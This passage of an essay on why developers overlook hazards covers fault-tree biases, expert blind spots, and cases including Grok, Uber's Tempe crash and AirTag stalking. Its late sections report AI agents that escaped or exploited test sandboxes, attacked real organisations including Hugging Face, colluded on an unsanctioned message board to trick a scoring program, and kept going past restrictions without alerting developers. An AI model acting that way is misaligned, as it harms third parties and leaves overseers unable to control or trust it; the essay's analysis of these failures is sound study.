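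These groups' letters are public, but nobody seems to have counted how often their predictions are right. Luck is still an unlikely explanation here, because fifteen organisations agreed on one prediction about one product and named the change that would bring it about. Rival developers, not only critics, had evidently thought of the hazard and acted on it. The organisations' letter quotes Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, who wrote on 5 August that Google's and OpenAI's video generators had safeguards against nudity and celebrity deepfakes.

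The company's explanations varied. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from the Grok account admitting "lapses in safeguards", though the chatbot generates that account's posts. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that X's safety team blamed users for requesting illegal images and threatened to suspend them. By 15 January, X said it had taken measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator.

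European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of the company's three reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. X had therefore listed the general hazard but discounted it, and had left out the product that would make it worse. X wrote these reports for a regulator, and xAI's internal records may have been more thorough. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into, among other things, whether X should have filed a separate assessment before adding Grok's functions. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was also still open in October.

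Some critics doubt that xAI overlooked anything. *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Winters, 2026), written for the Consumer Federation of America, blames "foreseeable and purposeful choices". According to a summary by Singer, Chun and colleagues (2026), 35 state attorneys general accused xAI of designing some of the behaviour as "a feature, not a bug". If these critics are right, xAI accepted a risk it understood, and a better hazard list would not have helped. The August letter shows what outsiders foresaw but not what xAI's staff thought, so it can't settle this.

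Other confident warnings have been less accurate. Before the 2024 elections, many politicians, journalists and researchers warned that AI deepfakes might decide them. Deepfakes did circulate, including a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, but there is no good evidence that they decided a national election. Most of these warnings were about a technology in general, so one famous fake and a close result would have made them look right. The warnings may also have prompted precautions that reduced the harm. The Grok letter and the election warnings are one hit and one miss, both well known, so they can't be used to estimate how often critics are right.

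### "Nobody can anticipate everything"

Fischhoff accepts part of this defence. He writes that occasional surprises are inevitable when information is limited, and that it is unfair to condemn decision-makers without also admitting that the system is fallible and trying to improve it. The defence applies to the splashing drain taps at the Danish distillation unit, and it would also apply to a team that had ignored most of 5,000 guesses about its refund agent.

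It is much weaker when somebody has named the hazard and the precaution is cheap. American courts often use a rule from Judge Learned Hand, under which a company should take a precaution if the probability of harm *P* is greater than the precaution's cost *B* divided by the loss *L*. For the drawbridge, that threshold was 10%, close enough to people's estimates for hindsight to change the verdict. If the operator had cost $1,000 a year, the threshold would have been 0.1%, and the planners and the jurors would probably have agreed.

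xAI's app already had a limit on real photos. Keeping a similar limit on X might have cost the company some users and publicity, but probably little engineering work, so even a modest chance of mass abuse would have justified it.

Developers who expect surprises also have reason to prepare for them by releasing a feature to a few people first, watching how they use it and being ready to switch it off. Grok's photo editing stayed open to non-paying users for about ten days. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

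## Why do the people who know a system best overlook its failures?

A safety team of two or three people is bound to miss some hazards, but larger and more experienced teams miss them too. Both English hospital teams left omitted doses off their lists, and in one of Suokas's cases the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. Knowing a system well usually helps people see how it can fail, but psychologists have found that knowledge can also hinder them, and that a list can mislead experts and beginners alike. Some of these effects keep people from thinking of a failure at all, while others make a failure they have thought of seem too unlikely to matter.

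### Pruning bias

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 article), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one to show why a car might fail to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. Other students did the same with a tree that lacked three of the six named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

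Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". Other students saw a tree without the first three branches. If they had noticed the gaps, they should have moved the missing causes to "all other problems", raising its share to 46.8%. They put it at 14% and gave most of the difference to the branches they could still see. For example, they attributed 43.2% of failures to the battery, compared with 26.4% among students who saw the full tree.

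Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report these figures along with those for a different cut-down tree and for professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average:

| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the cut-down tree | What it should have been | Share of the needed rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
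| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

This is *pruning bias*, the tendency to treat a list of causes as nearly complete even when large parts are missing. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because on the same pruned tree the mechanics made 41% of the needed adjustment and the students only 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics in all, and they still failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

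In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened fault tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. This result matters more for hazard lists than the percentages do. If it carries over, a manager who reads a short list may conclude that the system is safe, when the writers of the list only stopped early.

### Why people don't notice the gaps

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for pruning bias:

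- *Availability*: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the label "all other problems" brings few to mind.
- *Ambiguity*: people are unsure where one branch ends and another begins, so they put a missing cause under a branch that is still there. A corroded cable could go under either the battery or the starting system.
- *Credibility*: people assume that whoever drew the tree knew the subject and included everything important.

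To distinguish between the three explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the tree's cover story and, in another part of the study, watched people generate causes themselves. A team should prompt itself for more causes if the problem is availability, and make its categories clearer if the problem is ambiguity. Credibility is the hardest of the three to treat as a mistake, because a list from a competent colleague is some evidence that nothing big is missing. A reader who trusts such a list too much mainly needs to know how the colleague made it.

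Some direct evidence supports the availability explanation. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found pruning bias among hospitality managers, and the bias shrank when the managers first generated further causes themselves. Generating causes doesn't make the fault tree's author less credible or its categories much clearer, so the bias probably arose simply because the managers didn't have the missing causes in mind.

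But asking for more causes can also backfire. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people asked for more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people asked for fewer. The longer task felt harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. A team that struggles to think of a tenth hazard may draw the same conclusion, although the difficulty may just as easily come from the limits of the team's knowledge.

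In the same article, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by the pruning, though they still didn't adjust for it fully. Further experiments suggest this is because people with less knowledge relied on how easily reasons came to mind, whereas those with more relied on the reasons they recalled. Together with the mechanics' results, this is fairly good evidence that pruning bias affects everyone who reads an incomplete list, and experts somewhat less than others.

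Availability also distorts judgments when nothing has been removed. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how often Americans died of 41 causes. The participants ranked homicide above diabetes and stomach cancer, both of which killed more people. They generally overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated undramatic ones that kill one person at a time. Their estimates also correlated with coverage in two newspapers (at about 0.70), although the newspapers may have followed their readers' interests as much as they shaped them.

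An omitted antibiotic dose is a quiet failure of this kind, which may be why both hospital teams missed it, although nobody has tested this. Experience can also lead people to underestimate how bad a failure can get. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people who managed land on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as about the worst they needed to worry about.

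### The curse of knowledge

People who know something find it hard to judge how things look to someone who doesn't. This is the *curse of knowledge*, and hindsight bias is a special case of it. A simple model treats a person's prediction about a newcomer as a weighted average:

prediction = *w* × (what I would do) + (1 − *w*) × (what the newcomer will do)

If *w* is 0, people set their own knowledge aside completely, and if it is 1, they assume that everyone shares it. Suppose a developer can set up a product in 5 minutes and a newcomer needs 30. If *w* is 0.4, the developer will predict that the newcomer needs 20 minutes (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30), which allows for some of the newcomer's inexperience but is still 10 minutes too low.

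*The Curse of Expertise* (Hinds, 1999) tested this with mobile phones, which were then new to many people. Participants with different amounts of experience predicted how long a first-time user would take to learn tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert the participants were, the more they underestimated the time, according to a summary by the training company OpenSesame. Hinds found the same pattern in a second study, in which participants gained their expertise in the laboratory. Prompts meant to correct the predictions, such as reminders of possible difficulties, did little to improve the experts' estimates. People with moderate experience may have been the best judges, since they knew the task but still remembered finding it hard.

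Experts can misjudge what novices know without assuming that other people are like them. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made their estimates worse, apparently because it took away useful cues, such as the feeling that a question is hard, which fades once someone learns the answer. If this is right, a developer who tries to think like a beginner lacks the most useful evidence and would do better to watch an actual beginner.

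The curse of knowledge probably leads developers to leave out of their hazard lists the mistakes they can no longer imagine making. But the experiments measured predictions of time and knowledge, not hazard lists. Someone who underestimates how long people take to learn a phone won't necessarily overlook the harm those people might do with it. The curse of knowledge also can't explain failures that involve no user, such as the faulty control system at the Danish distillation unit.

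### Does expertise narrow what people look for?

Experts think quickly in their own field partly because they search selectively. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reviews a study in which chess masters immediately came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves, most of them worse. Selective search helps when the good options are familiar, but a wider search may be better for finding an unfamiliar failure.

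Larrick and Feiler argue that expertise can entrench people's thinking, so that they fit each new case to an old pattern. They cite a study by Wood and Lynch in which consumers who knew more about allergy medicines learned less about a new one, because they acted as if they already knew what there was to know. When given a simple cue that the product was new, the knowledgeable consumers paid attention and learned more than the others.

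The evidence from chess is more mixed. *Inflexibility of Experts* gave players problems that had both a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even some experts from finding the better one, but this happened less the more expert the players were. So it would be a mistake to replace experienced engineers with beginners in the hope of catching overlooked failures.

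Larrick and Feiler stress that real expertise develops only where events are reasonably predictable and people get prompt, clear feedback. Chess players, for example, find out quickly when they have made a bad move. Developers get this kind of feedback on whether their code runs and how fast it is, but very little on rare failures, which may take years to appear or may affect people they never hear from. A developer who is an expert on how a system works can therefore be little better than a beginner on how it fails. Mechanics are better placed to learn about failures because they see broken cars every day.

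### Blind spots in programming interfaces

An *application programming interface* (API) lets programmers use ready-made functions without reading the code inside them. This saves work, but a function may do more than its users expect. An API *blind spot* is a misunderstanding of how a function behaves that causes programmers to leave a security hole in their software.

In *API Blindspots*, Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) gave 109 developers, 70 of them professionals, six puzzles, each a short Java program. Four puzzles used a function with a known blind spot and two used a harmless one. In one puzzle, a web application changes the date on a server by passing whatever text it receives to the operating system. The developers had to choose the true statement about this code from five options. The right answer was that the code might do more than change the date, since someone could type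 a date followed by a command to shut the server down.

In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, Brun, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 129 other developers and new puzzles in the language Python. The results were similar:

| | Correct without a blind spot | Correct with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 46% | 29% |
| Python | 74% | 36% |

In both languages, developers' years of programming, technical proficiency and skill in the language did not predict how many blind-spot puzzles they solved. Developers also didn't find these puzzles harder or less familiar than the others, so they had no sense that the puzzles were unusual. Brun and colleagues conclude that having one experienced developer review all the code is not enough of a safeguard.

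There are three reasons to be cautious about treating this as strong evidence that insiders' experience doesn't protect them. The multiple-choice questions were about security on the blind-spot puzzles and about what the code did on the others, so some of the gap may come from the questions rather than the functions. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the Java developers did only slightly better than chance on the blind-spot puzzles, which leaves little room for any effect of experience to show. The developers also spent about half an hour reading a stranger's code, whereas people writing a hazard list have worked on the system for months.

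Brun and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show why the blind spots caused mistakes. The developers may have missed the danger, or they may have known of it and found the code harder to follow as a result. The researchers speculate that experience might bring overconfidence that cancels out its benefits. Good long-term memory was the only personal trait that predicted success on the Python puzzles, perhaps because it helped developers recall similar problems. That would fit with availability, since developers benefit from having met a problem only if they can recall it.

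Attention probably matters too. The researchers didn't tell the developers that the study was about security, and Brun and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers thought little about security while coding but considered it once someone brought it up. Many of the developers in this study may therefore have had the knowledge they needed but not used it. People asked to write a hazard list know they should think about what could go wrong, so they should do somewhat better than people who think they only have to read code.

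### Optimism bias and the planning fallacy

*Optimism bias* is the tendency to rate bad outcomes as less likely for oneself or one's own project than the evidence warrants. It mostly affects how likely a listed failure seems, rather than whether the failure gets listed. Builders who think their customers are unusually honest can still write down "customers make false claims" and then rate it as a minor risk.

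The classic evidence is Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism about Future Life Events* (1980), which asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, the students thought they were more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. In a second study, some students listed what affected their own chances of eight events, and others read these lists before making their estimates. The readers were less optimistic than students who hadn't seen the lists, but still somewhat optimistic. Without the lists, students had apparently been thinking about their own advantages and forgetting that other people had advantages too.

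Optimism can also come from an accurate reading of misleading experience. Slovic and colleagues point out that a bad driver can tailgate and speed on trip after trip without an accident, and each safe arrival looks like proof of skill. Six months without a serious incident reassures a product's developers in the same way. But a product with a 5% chance of a serious incident each month has about a 74% chance of going six months without one (0.95⁶).

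### How much measured optimism is real?

Harris and Hahn (2011) argued that Weinstein's method can make people appear optimistic when none of them are. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies will have a serious data leak next year, and that each company knows whether it will be one of them. The average chance is 10%. Ninety companies know that their own chance is 0%, 10 points below average, and ten know that theirs is 100%, 90 points above average, so the differences add up to zero.

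But surveys usually ask for an answer on a short scale, say from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 90 safe companies might reasonably answer −1. The other ten can't go above +3, however certain they are. The average answer is then

(90 × −1 + 10 × 3) / 100 = −0.6

and a researcher would report that companies are optimistic about data leaks, although every one of them was right.

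Small samples add to the problem. About a third of the time, a survey of ten of these companies would include none of the unlucky ones, and every company surveyed would claim to be safer than average. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, as Slovic and colleagues found with causes of death, so someone who judges their own risk correctly will place it below an average they have set too high. Because the bad events in these surveys are mostly rare, all of these effects push the results toward apparent optimism.

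Weinstein and others replied in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (Shepperd, Klein and colleagues, 2013). The paper argued that people are too optimistic when their estimates are compared with an objective standard, not only when they compare themselves with other people, and that artefacts of the comparison scale can't explain this. The dispute then moved to experiments in which people estimate their chance of some misfortune, learn the average rate and estimate again. They seem to revise more after good news than after bad. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that this too could be a statistical artefact, and Garrett and Sharot (2017) answered that the effect survived when they corrected for the problems.

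Harris and Hahn have a good case against the simple comparison surveys, and their argument also applies to criticism of AI companies. If every developer says its own product is less likely than average to cause a disaster, most of them will turn out to be right, so the statement alone isn't evidence of bias.

The *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, is much harder to explain away, because researchers can compare each prediction with that project's outcome. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even assuming everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they predicted only 49. In the same set of studies, people did not underestimate how long other people's tasks would take. People predicting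 their own work imagined the steps to completion and largely ignored how similar work had gone before, which an observer would look at.

A late thesis is different from an accident, but a team that plans a product launch by imagining the steps to success may well judge its hazards the same way. The team will probably also have less time for testing than it planned.

Experts can be too sure of their estimates without being especially optimistic. Slovic and colleagues describe an exercise in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the seven ranges included it. This was one embankment, so a single unusual feature could have misled them all. Larrick and Feiler report a broader test, in which information technology experts answered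 questions about their field more accurately than students did but gave narrower ranges. Both groups' 90% ranges included the right answer less than half the time. Premortems are often supposed to correct this kind of overconfidence.

### Which mechanism explains which misses?

Pruning bias and availability can both explain failures that nobody imagined. Availability affects which failures come to mind, and pruning bias then makes the resulting list look finished, so the team stops looking and its reviewers don't ask for more. The builders of the refund agent wrote six sensible items and had no particular reason to feel that a seventh was missing. The curse of knowledge explains a narrower set of unimagined failures, mainly those that begin when someone doesn't know what the developers know.

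Optimism and overconfidence fit the failures that a team listed and then discounted. But people can also underestimate risk because they didn't think of some failures. People who saw a cut-down fault tree rated the overall chance of failure lower, and the planning fallacy comes partly from obstacles that people never considered. OpenAI's underestimate of the model that broke into Hugging Face may have come from overconfidence, or it may have been a reasonable estimate that turned out to be wrong. One case isn't enough to tell, and detecting overconfidence would require checking whether a series of a developer's pre-release estimates was too low on average.

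None of these mechanisms explains why a warning, once given, fails to reach the hazard list. The support worker who spotted the refund agent's store-credit problem had overcome all of them.

The participants in these experiments were students, mechanics, managers, phone users and programmers. None of the studies tested people who develop AI models on the hazards of their own systems, and developers' results could differ in either direction. Developers train a model rather than write out its behaviour, so they may know less about how it works than a mechanic knows about a car, and the curse of knowledge may affect them less. But mechanics closed more of the gap in the fault tree than students did, presumably because they had seen many cars that wouldn't start, and developers of a new kind of AI system have no comparable history of failures to draw on.

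## Why do teams imagine the wrong users, attackers and surroundings?

Teams usually begin a hazard list from a description of what their system is for. The description names a user, a task and a place, and the team asks what could go wrong when that user does that task there. This is a reasonable start, but the team has already assumed who uses the system, who might want to do harm with it, who else is nearby, and where the system's boundary lies. Hazards that break one of these assumptions are hard to think of, even with more time.

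The builders of the refund agent pictured a customer writing to the shop about a purchase. All six items on their list fit that picture, but the three missing failures don't. The builders didn't count the bank that reverses a disputed charge as part of their system. The person who claims store credit with the order number from a parcel may be a neighbour or a courier, and the customer never takes part in the conversation. The builders also pictured dishonest customers acting alone, not as a crowd.

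### Failures of imagination

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) suggests that developers often fail to anticipate harm because their picture of the future is too simple. The phrase "failure of imagination" comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who contrasted it with "failure of nerve", the inability to imagine entirely new possibilities. AI researchers now seldom lack nerve, since they tend to think AI can solve almost anything, but they may still have a poor idea of who will be affected.

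Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to see what researchers write when asked about harm. The conference began in 2020 to ask for a statement of each paper's possible social effects. Some authors counted only benefits to companies or governments, and treated "harm" as an obstacle to using the technology or as a mass disaster. Some expected bad intentions from users but not from developers. One team wrote that a failure of its method would confuse engineers but have no "negative ethical or societal consequences".

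The people missing from such statements are often neither users nor developers. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the examples of an academic whom students rate on a website and a musician whose songs a streaming service ranks. A system's use can also change. Some programs that detect emotion in text were first built to analyse product reviews and later used to predict suicidal intent, where a hazard list written for product reviews would have been little help.

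The evidence for this argument is thin. Boyarskaya and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture, don't count how often each theme appeared, and read only papers that were online before a workshop deadline. The researchers who wrote those papers also had a reason to present their work favourably, so some may have left out harms they had imagined. A short statement in a research paper is also much less thorough than a hazard analysis of a product.

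Teams can overlook some hazards before they start listing them, when they decide what counts as the system. In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) imagine that the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers a chatbot to veterans who are waiting to see a counsellor. If a team analyses only the app, the obvious hazards are bad answers. Including the clinics reveals that veterans may also give up on human counselling, and that officials may use the app's popularity to justify cutting appointments. Better answers could make both more likely.

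But a team can't include everything. The clinics depend on a budget, which depends on an election, and a list that went that far would be useless. A team can at least write down where it stopped, so a reader who knows about clinics can object.

### The security mindset

Security professionals call the habit of questioning such assumptions the security mindset. In his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. His example was a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company posted the ants. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card.

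The company had assumed that whoever filled in the card lived at the address. The refund agent's builders made nearly the same assumption about order numbers. Both systems work for the users their makers had in mind, so testing them with honest customers would not reveal the problem.

Schneier wondered how much of this habit people can learn, and praised a university course in which students wrote security reviews of everyday products. His essay draws on experience and doesn't measure whether people with the mindset find more hazards. Brun and colleagues cite earlier studies in which programmers considered security once someone mentioned it, which suggests that a prompt can partly substitute for the mindset. A lack of prompting might also help explain why developers write so little about malicious use in their model cards.

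Many accidents involve no attacker, so an analyst who looks only for attackers can miss them. For example, someone who asks only how a thief would use a delivery robot may not ask what happens when a child runs in front of it.

### Bystanders: the Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

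The NTSB found that Uber's design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. This mattered because the software used an object's type to predict where it would go next. Each time the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it did not detect that Herzberg was moving steadily into the car's path. When it identified an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds remained, and Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid sudden stops for false alarms.

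This is hard to put down to hindsight, because people cross roads in the wrong place every day. Roughly three quarters of American pedestrian deaths occur away from intersections. At the site in Tempe, brick paths on the central strip looked like walkways, and the nearest crosswalk was about 110 metres away. Whoever put up the signs telling pedestrians not to cross there had foreseen that people would try.

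Still, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the developers' omission of such a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors.

Uber's engineers obviously knew that people jaywalk. They may not have connected that knowledge to the way their software predicted movement, in which case nobody imagined this failure. Or they may have imagined it but discounted it because they trusted the operator to brake. The NTSB also found that Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for safety, so the division may not have had a proper hazard list at all.

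### Ill-meaning users: Apple's AirTag

Apple began selling the AirTag, a $29 tracker the size of a large coin, on 30 April 2021. Owners attach it to keys or a bag and find it with the help of other people's Apple devices. Someone can also hide one in another person's car to track them. Apple anticipated this and advertised features to discourage it. An iPhone would alert its owner if a stranger's AirTag was travelling with them, and an AirTag separated from its owner for three days would make a sound when it moved.

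Within days, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler had a colleague track him with an AirTag and described gaps in its protections. The three-day countdown restarted whenever the AirTag came near its owner's phone, so a victim who lived with the stalker might never hear the alarm. People with Android phones got no automatic alert. Later in May, Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Wired* that Apple's precautions worked best against a stranger following an iPhone user, but many stalkers are current or former partners.

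These warnings are dated and name the product and the harm, but they came after the launch, so they can't show on their own that Apple could have known beforehand. Better evidence is that domestic violence organisations were already dealing with people who tracked their partners with phones and GPS devices. Galperin had campaigned for years against "stalkerware", hidden software that people install on a partner's phone.

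In June 2021 Apple replaced the three days with a random interval of 8 to 24 hours. That December it released an Android app, but people had to download it and start a scan themselves. In 2022 it added a warning during setup that tracking people without their consent is a crime in many places. In May 2024, after agreeing on a common standard, Apple and Google introduced automatic alerts for unknown trackers on both iPhones and Android phones.

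Apple said in 2022 that misuse of AirTags was rare. That year the news site Motherboard obtained 150 police reports mentioning AirTags from eight American police departments. In 50 of them, women had called the police after receiving tracking alerts, and half of these women suspected a particular man, such as a former partner. The reports show that partners were part of the problem, but not how common stalking with AirTags is, since they include only people who noticed the tracking and went to the police.

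Apple had clearly imagined stalking. It may have chosen three days as a compromise, because a shorter interval also bothers people who borrow a relative's keys. If so, Apple gave less weight to the risk to people who live with their stalker. Or perhaps nobody on the team pictured the stalker coming home every evening. Apple's announcements describe what it changed, but not what the team considered before the launch.

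### Surroundings: AI agents that left their tests

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can attack computers. Testers give the model a fictional target in a *sandbox*, a computing environment isolated from other systems, and ask it to find a hidden piece of information. To measure the model's full ability, they leave out some of the safeguards that released models have. The test is safe only if the sandbox contains the model or the model stops when it should.

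In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, and neither company had noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, also in a test by Irregular.

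The mistaken assumption here was that the test was isolated. Anthropic explains that the danger was easy to overlook because a test containing only fictional companies may seem low-risk. But that is true only if nothing gets out of the test. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its own defences, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other firms.

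The incidents were also so rare that a spot check would probably have missed them. The first three involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have about a 96% chance of seeing none. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, using automated checks after the tests ended.

At first Anthropic mainly blamed the open connection, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September 2026 it published a longer assessment that revised this view. Its researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in its run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A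 different model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

So the assumption that a model would stop when it reached a limit or saw that it might hurt someone had also failed. A separate case supports this reading. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a faulty sandbox can't explain the unauthorised actions the model took. In October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, and in most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

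Anthropic then tried to reproduce the problem in a simulation where the task had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, two newer models. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models that caused harm correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake.

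Anthropic seems to have known about the separate parts of this failure without imagining them together, as with the refund agent's double refund. The company says its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the limits set. But it had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards, and doesn't consider them a new kind of misalignment.

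One decision does look like discounting. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one included exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it, and now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake. The company had some reason for its choice at the time, including weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

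### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI's incident for METR, an independent evaluator, which included six days of work at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program.

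OpenAI, like Anthropic, had meant its sandboxes to be isolated from the internet, but here the agents broke out instead of finding an open connection. OpenAI also seems to have assumed that the agents would work alone, since it put each in its own sandbox, but they found a way to cooperate. The assumption that they would stop at a restriction was also wrong. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that attacking real companies had nothing to do with their task, and most continued. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

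OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. This may partly explain the gap, because developers who ask what could go wrong when customers use a model can easily skip one that will never have customers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

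### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

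OpenAI objects that California is singling it out. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. This is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't help OpenAI much on whether it could have foreseen the problem, because if every lab knew about it before July, OpenAI should have known too. The reply is stronger if the other labs recognised the problem only after the attack, as Anthropic's review of its own tests suggests.

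OpenAI had certainly imagined the general hazard, since it built a sandbox to keep something from getting out. Uber's operator and Apple's alerts were also precautions against a general danger. Each of the three precautions rested on an assumption that turned out to be false. A hazard list with the entry "model escapes; control: sandbox" can look complete even if nobody has asked what would make the sandbox fail.

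It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen hundreds of agents organising an attack on another company. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators, who has no obvious reason to make excuses for OpenAI, found the incident startling. Hindsight also tends to inflate judgments like "entirely foreseeable". But OpenAI didn't have to predict the details to see that it should monitor a capable model with its safeguards removed.

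The phrase "ignored or missed" leaves open what went wrong inside the company. Staff may have seen the signs and thought them minor, which would fit Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated the model. Or one team may have seen them and not told the people running the tests. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training as early as May, but this doesn't show who knew about it then. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research can't settle the question either, because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards.

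Katzman and colleagues propose that policymakers judge whether a harm was "reasonably foreseeable" by looking at whom the developers consulted, what methods they used to try to anticipate the harm and what they did about the risks they found. This would reduce the influence of hindsight, since developers make those choices before anyone knows the outcome. It would also require internal company records. Bonta says OpenAI has so far provided mostly public information and redacted messages, while Pusateri says the company has cooperated constructively and will continue to.

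## How do organisations lose warnings they already have?

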